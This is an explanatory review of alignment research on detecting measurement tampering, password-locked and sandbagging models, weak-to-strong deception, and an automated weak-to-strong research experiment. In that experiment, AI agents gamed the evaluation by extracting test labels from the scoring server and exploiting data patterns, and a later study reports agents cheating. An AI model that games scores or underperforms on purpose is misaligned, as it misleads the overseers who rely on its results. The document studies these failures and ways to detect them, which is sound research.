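Probing for Bob's errors is easy in one respect, because a single word in the prompt determines whether the model errs. The SmartVault input has no such marker to show that the camera feed is fake. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets closer to the SmartVault case. Each example has several measurements of one outcome, and the task is to distinguish real success from tampering that makes the measurements falsely indicate success.

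The simplest dataset consists of short Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that initially contains a diamond. Three checks stand in for sensors.

| What happens | Diamond still there? | Shine | Hardness | Printed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The robber takes the diamond | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The robber takes the diamond, leaving an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |

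The training data consist of 5,000 trusted programs, in which all the checks match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted programs. The untrusted programs include more complicated actions, and 10% of them are fake successes like the one in the bottom row. The method gets the results of the checks for all the programs, but no labels showing which successes are fake.

The other datasets follow the same plan. One consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI system with a profit target, and the measurements are an auditor's three checks of the bank balance. In another, the task is to judge whether a computer program is correct, given its test results. The trusted programs are at most four lines long, and some longer programs pass every test but are wrong. The fourth is an artificial exercise in rewriting text according to a list of rules.

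A model first learns to predict the measurements, and to do this it presumably has to represent any theft, like the predictor in the SmartVault. Roger and colleagues tried four main ways to get at that information:

- **Evidence of tampering.** Train a probe to separate untrusted cases where the measurements disagree from trusted cases. A disagreement often means that an attempt at tampering failed.
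- **Dirtiness.** Train a probe to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones, hoping that fake successes look stranger than real ones.
- **Concept erasure.** Remove from the activations the direction that predicts whether all measurements pass, then train a probe on the trusted cases with what remains.
- **Exclusion.** Leave part of the untrusted data out when training the model's overall prediction, so that the prediction depends less on signs of tampering.

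The score is the AUC for telling real successes from fake ones, so 0.5 is chance. The simple baselines include fine-tuning a model on the trusted cases and hoping it generalises.

| Method | Diamond | Stories | Text rules | Program correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of tampering | Above baselines | Best | Above baselines | Below baselines |
| Dirtiness | Above baselines | Above baselines | Above baselines | Below baselines |
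| Concept erasure | Above baselines | Above baselines | No clear gain | Below baselines |
| Exclusion | Above baselines | Poor | No clear gain | Below baselines |

Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the diamond results. They say in one place that none of the four methods comes close to a probe trained on the correct answers, and in another that all four do. On the stories, such a probe was almost perfect, and the best method fell well short of it. A probe trained only on the trusted stories, which are simple, scored clearly below 0.5 on the complicated ones, so it tended to score fake successes above real ones.

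Two things may explain the failures on the text and program datasets. The models were worse at predicting whether all measurements would pass (AUCs of 0.75 and 0.80, against 0.93 for the diamond dataset and 0.91 for the stories). The text and program datasets also lack failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence. In the diamond dataset, a thief who fakes only two of the three sensors makes them disagree, and a probe can learn from that. Presumably a system that never failed in this way would be much harder to catch. The benchmark doesn't test this, because its examples are fixed and can't adapt to avoid detection.

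### Abilities that need a password

Reading an answer from a model's activations doesn't make the model give that answer. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied how much training it takes to restore an ability that a model has but doesn't show. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to restore the good performance without the password.

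The locked model's score when given the password serves as the ceiling. Unlike the usual strong ceiling, this score measures only what the model could already do.

The models had about seven billion parameters and mostly imitated a one-billion-parameter model when locked. When a task required a long answer, such as a program or a worked solution, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were little better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Demonstrations from one subject also restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

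Weak demonstrations were less effective. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B became more accurate than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own score with the password, however many answers they trained on. This is weak-to-strong generalization with a known latent capability, so the shortfall can't be explained by overestimating what the models could do.

Part of any gain may also depend little on the quality of the demonstrations. On two of the four tasks, accuracy rose slightly when the models trained on answers from the model they had learned to imitate when locked. This effect is much like the gains from random rewards, though Greenblatt and colleagues estimate that it explains only a small part of the recovery from good demonstrations.

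They also tried reinforcement learning, which suits cases where people can recognise a good answer but can't write one. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64, and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the performance on writing code and on explaining mistakes in code. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a poor model that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. Training first on a few demonstrations of middling quality helped.

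### Models that underperform on purpose

A password-locked model stands in for a model that is sandbagging, or hiding what it can do during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and another team had to find those two. The second team classified one model correctly without training the models, and two after training them.

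Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at detecting it. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But it sometimes also raised honest models' scores, so a rise in score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Demonstrations of tasks on which the models were already doing their best did not help. Recovery did spread between subjects in the password experiments, but there the model was underperforming in every subject. Demonstrations from a subject that Greenblatt and colleagues had not locked were no more efficient than any others.

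Training a model on a weaker model's answers can also recover much of an ability that experimenters deliberately hid. The amount recovered depends on how they hid it, and recovery is easier if the model was also trained to give good answers when the prompt contains a password.

### Errors where the supervisor can't see them

The models discussed so far make errors because researchers trained them to. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) ask whether ordinary weak-to-strong training could produce weak-to-strong deception, in which a student behaves well where its supervisor can judge its behavior but badly where the supervisor can't.

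A weak model teaches a stronger one to prefer the harmless of two responses. The researchers then repeat the training with a second goal that competes with harmlessness. In the explicit version, the loss rewards the student for favoring the harmful response, but only when it already does. In the implicit version, the student also trains on correct labels for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. Comparing each student with one trained without the second goal shows which answers became wrong because of the conflict.

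Yang and colleagues count a case as known to a model if the model, after training on correct labels, gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.75. Their measure is

deception score = spoiled answers known to the strong model but not the weak one / all spoiled answers

With GPT-2 and OPT models as reward models, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. Scores were higher when the student was more capable or the supervisor was less capable. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 models, directly on preferences.

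Yang and colleagues treat any positive score as a sign of deception, but a student that lost answers at random would also have a positive score. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, and 250 are known only to the strong model. Without the conflict, the student gets 800 right, including 240 of the 250. If the conflict makes the student lose 80 of those 800 at random, about 24 of the lost answers will be among the 240, so the score is about 24/80, or 0.30.

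The loss may also concentrate the errors there by itself. Let w be the supervisor's probability for the harmless response and f the student's. In the explicit version, when f is below 0.5, the push on the student's log-odds is

w − 1.5f

When f is just below 0.5, this equals w − 0.75. If the supervisor's confidence is above 0.75, training pushes f back above 0.5. If it is lower, the student can get stuck on the harmful side. With w at 0.6, f settles at 0.4. So the conflict should do the most damage where the supervisor's confidence is below 0.75, which is where the paper counts a case as unknown to the supervisor. This effect doesn't require the student to represent what the supervisor knows.

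Yang and colleagues report similar patterns with other thresholds, and in the preference training the student sees only which response the supervisor chose. But a supervisor chooses less consistently when it is unsure, so the student probably learns less firmly from those cases, and a competing goal would override what it learned from them first.

The researchers tried to check whether the score rises only because a stronger student knows more. With GPT-2 XL as the supervisor, the score grew faster than the share of cases known only to the student, and they conclude that stronger models are more prone to deceive. But the score could also grow faster without deception, if the conflict spoils only answers that the supervisor doesn't know. For example, suppose the supervisor doesn't know the answer in 60% of all cases. If the cases known only to the student grew from 10% to 30% of all cases,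 the score would rise from about 0.17 to 0.50.

Even without a conflict, students trained on weak labels made a larger share of their errors in this region as they became more capable. The paper acknowledges that wrong labels from the supervisor could explain this and that its results can't separate the two causes.

One remedy, training only on labels that were both correct and confident, did not lower the deception score. Another, bootstrapping, placed an intermediate model between the weak one and Mistral 7B. It raised accuracy and consistently lowered the score, though much of the problem remained. Yang and colleagues suggest that the intermediate model's knowledge covers some cases that the weak model's doesn't. That would help whether the student was exploiting gaps in its supervisor's knowledge or merely getting weak guidance.

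"Deception" therefore seems too strong a word for these results. The pattern is still concerning, because an auditor who knows no more than the supervisor would miss many of the spoiled answers, whatever caused them.

### Planted behavior may be easier to undo

A little training is enough to make a model err when it sees the name Bob, and perhaps enough to undo that behavior. A habit that formed over all of pretraining might be much harder to remove. If so, the same methods would work less well on natural failures than their success on planted behavior suggests.

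Greenblatt and colleagues raise several such doubts about their own models. The rule that locks a model may be far simpler than whatever hides a capability naturally. In a real case, the model may also produce fewer outputs that reinforcement learning can reward. And the hidden ability may be unusually salient, because the researchers had just trained the model to display it when given the password. Mallen and colleagues also trained their models to display the hidden knowledge, in their case by giving correct answers to prompts with Alice.

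To test the first doubt, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models of 18 million parameters to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some learned the task first and acquired the lock through fine-tuning, while others trained with the lock from the start. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but they all unlocked eventually, and the number of demonstrations was still small. This result helps answer the doubt, but the models had no pretraining on text. The question of salience also remains open, because these models, too, practised the full task with the password.

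Other evidence also suggests that the method of planting matters. Mallen and colleagues' best probe had a PGR of 0.76 on models fine-tuned with low-rank updates, and 0.69 when fine-tuning had changed all the parameters. Some planted habits disappear after unrelated training, such as teaching the model to talk like a pirate. A method that removes such a habit may be no more effective than unrelated training, so unrelated training is a sensible control, much like training on meaningless labels.

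Planted behavior can also be harder to detect than behavior that arises naturally. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models learned to underperform directly, without writing out any reasoning that could expose them. A model that sandbagged as part of a plan might reveal the plan in its reasoning, but it might also resist attempts to restore its performance, which their models did not.

Natural cases would be better evidence, but Greenblatt and colleagues used planted ones because few natural failures of elicitation are known. If a method can't recover planted knowledge that researchers have made simple and salient, we have little reason to trust it with knowledge that is neither. If it succeeds, we learn that it can work, but not how often it would work on a model that nobody had set up to fail.

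## An automated search for better methods in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the search for better weak-to-strong methods to a team of AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 at predicting which of two chatbot responses is better, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23. In 2023, this had been the worst of the three tasks, with students usually recovering about 10% of the gap. But the agents' score is not fully comparable to a usual PGR, because they could check their predictions against the correct labels as often as they liked.

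### Nine agents and a scoring server

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. The training data and part of the test data came from two collections of comparisons, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The rest of the test data came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, to show whether a method also worked on a different kind of data.

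For the human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four known methods. These were plain training on the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, an unsupervised method in the same family as Internal Coherence Maximization, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. The best had a PGR of 0.23.

Nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. Each had its own workspace, the code for the human baselines and access to a forum where the agents shared findings. Each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Agents without these suggestions settled on similar ideas, mainly self-training, and according to Anthropic their final PGR was almost three times the human baseline.

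The comparison was uneven. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, build on the researchers' code and spend about 90 hours each. We don't know how far people would have got with the same freedom.

The workspaces contained no correct labels. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions for the test questions to a server, which returned the PGR. Agents could do this any number of times.

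### What the methods take from the student

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. They don't attribute the 0.97 result to any of these methods, but all five performed far above the human baseline.

| Method | Use of the weak labels | Information from the student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Choose the probe's direction, weight the examples, start the training | Activations, and consistency when the responses swap places | 0.93 |
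| EM posterior | Evidence to combine with the student's own opinion | Preferences before training, under several prompts | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Labels for the half of the data that passes a filter | Activations, to find labels that fit in with their neighbours | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Confident half first, then everything | None beyond ordinary training | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Train models that relabel the data | New labels, and how far the loss falls on each example | 0.62 |

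The method with a PGR of 0.93 builds on contrast-consistent search (CCS). In this method, the two versions of a question show the same responses in opposite orders.

1. Run the student on both versions of each training comparison, train a CCS probe on every layer and keep the one with the lowest loss.
2. Of the probe's two possible assignments of answers, choose the one that agrees with most of the weak labels.
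3. Resample the training data. Where probe and weak label agree, weight the example by the higher of their two confidences. Where they disagree, give it a weight close to zero.
4. Fine-tune the student for one pass on the resampled data, using the weak soft labels.
5. Try small random changes to the fine-tuned parameters, and move towards those that make the student more confident and consistent on 200 unlabelled training examples. Repeat this many times.
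6. Do all of this from 16 random starting points and average the resulting students' log-odds, leaving out the extremes.

Using weak labels for step 2 is sensible because, if the probe has found the right distinction, a supervisor that is right more than half the time can make this choice without correct labels.

Let p be the student's probability that the response shown first is better, and p′ the same probability after the responses swap places. The score in step 5 is the average of

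(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|)·|2p − 1|

A student that answers 0.9 with the responses in one order and 0.1 in the other scores 0.8. One that answers 0.9 in both orders, because it favours whichever response comes first, scores only 0.16. But a student that always prefers the longer response can also score 0.8, because this score, like the CCS loss, rewards any consistent preference. The earlier steps have to get the student to judge quality rather than length. The agents could tell whether a recipe had done this from the PGR the server gave them.

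The averaging in step 6 would probably also help a student trained on correct labels. Unless the ceiling model was averaged in the same way, some of the 0.93 comes from the ordinary benefit of averaging many models.

The EM posterior method treats the weak label as evidence from a witness of unknown reliability. It first asks the untrained student which response is better, using several prompts and both orders. It then estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example, based on the supervisor's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the two agree. Bayes' rule combines the label with the student's opinion:

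P(A is better | label) ∝ P(label | A is better)·P(A is better)

Suppose the student gives response A a probability of 0.7 and the supervisor labels B as better. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time on such examples, the combined probability for A is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37, which favors B. If the supervisor is right only 55% of the time, the combined probability is about 0.66, close to the student's original 0.7. The product target from 2023 works in the same way, but uses the supervisor's stated confidence instead of an estimate of its reliability. The student trains on the combined probabilities, and its new predictions replace its original ones in the second and final round.

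The MDL curriculum is much simpler. It trains for two epochs on the half of the data with the most confident weak labels, then for three epochs on all the data at half the learning rate. Its PGR is three times the human baseline, even though the researchers had also tuned a method that trains on confident labels. Either the schedule matters a great deal or the repeated scoring explains some of the difference.

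### How the agents gamed the evaluation

On a yes-or-no task, PGR can reveal individual labels. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points. Changing one prediction moves accuracy by 0.1 points and PGR by 0.005. If PGR rises, the new answer is correct, and if it falls, the old one was. Agents found this trick and used it on the five test questions where they were least certain. In our example, this would add only about 0.01 to PGR if their original answers to those five were no better than guesses. Using it on every question would give a perfect score.

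Agents also trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the one with the highest score and used it to train the next generation.

Wen and colleagues had built two more tasks, judging solutions to math problems and judging computer programs. On both, agents found ways to succeed without using weak labels or the student's knowledge. On the math task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On the coding task, they grouped programs by the model that had probably written them and learned which groups were more often right. They also wrote and ran tests for the programs, although the student was meant to judge the code. The researchers saw less of this behavior with chat preferences, so they used only that task for the main search.

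Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. But none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still gamed the score.

### When correct labels choose the method

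Even without these tricks, picking the highest score favours lucky runs. Suppose every run of a method is equally good, and two runs give different answers to 10% of the 1,000 test questions. With the same 20-point gap, the best run should beat the average by roughly the following amounts.

| Runs to choose from | Expected lead in PGR |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Luck of this kind is too small to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. A more serious possibility is that the search favoured methods suited to these two models and datasets. Such a method would have a high PGR on the chat test and on new questions from the same sources, but could fail on another task. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring made their test set in effect a validation set, the data researchers use to tune a method. Drawing part of the test from other collections does not fully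 prevent this problem, because on math and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on test questions of a different kind.

Earlier experiments mostly used correct labels to measure how much a student recovered. This search also used them to choose which methods to keep. The PGR of 0.97 on this task is therefore an upper estimate of what those methods would recover on a task without correct labels. It is still reasonable to develop a method on questions with known answers and then use it on questions without them, but its score has to come from a task the search didn't use.

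### Math, code and a production model

The researchers tested two of the agents' methods, developed on chat preferences, on math and code. They could adjust the methods' settings but not add or remove components. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which Anthropic describes as double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on math but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers from before training, which were much weaker on code.

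The 0.94 score is the best evidence that the search found a method that works beyond one dataset. But it comes from the same two models, and the settings had to be adjusted using some score, so it may be slightly too high.

The EM posterior method did not do as well in Anthropic's production training. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the student and a dataset about the helpfulness of responses, the best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the untrained model's preferences, which were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked the model to choose A or B in a single token, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have drawn out stronger preferences.

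The formula shows why faint preferences are a problem. If the student gives every response a probability of 0.5, the formula predicts that a supervisor will choose A half the time, whether it is right 80% of the time or only guessing. The method then cannot use the labels to estimate the supervisor's accuracy.

Anthropic's post calls this the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise says the winning method failed in production. But the method tested in production had a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences, so the trial doesn't show whether the method that reached 0.97 would have transferred. The authors' broader explanation is that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and data, and work elsewhere only if those features are present.

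### How much repeated scoring misleads

The code and data from the April experiment are public, but as of early October 2026 no one seems to have published an independent replication. Other work from 2026 suggests how misleading such a search can be.

In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent used data from six models to look for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. Over 34 attempts, the prediction error on those six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model that the agent never saw rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

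A score can mislead even when agents don't repeatedly revise their methods. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes a set of 114 methods that agents wrote in one attempt each. The quick score used to compare them tracked a fuller benchmark for most of the set, but the method with the highest quick score did badly on the full benchmark. Choosing from more attempts made that method more likely to be selected. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, using the April experiment's tricks as examples of how a score can fail to reflect quality.

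There is also evidence that reusing a test is often fairly harmless. For *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), researchers ran Claude-based agents on eight machine learning datasets and told them only whether each submission beat their previous best. The agents did at least as well as they did when shown full scores. They overfitted reliably when they could access the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints in that condition, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data.

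Theory suggests why less feedback is safer. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows that short descriptions can guarantee valid results even when analysts reuse data. In the simplest version, k yes-or-no replies can lead a given agent to at most 2^k final submissions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy on n questions then exceeds the true accuracy by no more than

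√((k·log 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 2,000 questions and δ at 0.05, the bound on the error is about 5 points after ten replies and 37 points after 800. The second bound is too loose to be useful, though the agents in *What Fits* did much better than this worst case. Yes-or-no replies also would not have stopped the April agents from extracting labels, because an agent could change one prediction and learn its label from whether the score beat the previous best. To prevent this, the server would also have to ignore very small improvements.

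Telling agents about a held-out test set may help too. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one coding agent memorised the examples used to score it. It stopped once it was told, in one paragraph, that there was also a held-out set, and its apparent lead over another agent disappeared.

### A follow-up with a separate test

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, two of whom had also worked on the April paper, published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery. These agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test examples, so they could not extract labels by changing one answer at a time.

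Agents improved their methods on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers used a separate benchmark to choose among the leading methods. The final test was an automated audit that had no part in the choice. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on that separate benchmark for all ten behaviors. When agents optimized for just one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, agents ran the same model again, hoping for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues also warn that the best of about 150 scored methods will look better than it is, because some of its lead is noise.

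This design addresses several weaknesses of the April experiment but does not replicate it, since the agents were not working with a weak supervisor's labels. It also depends on good benchmarks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research has no reliable measure of success, and that agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes those reviewers miss. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research without such a measure, and give eliciting a model's latent knowledge as an example.
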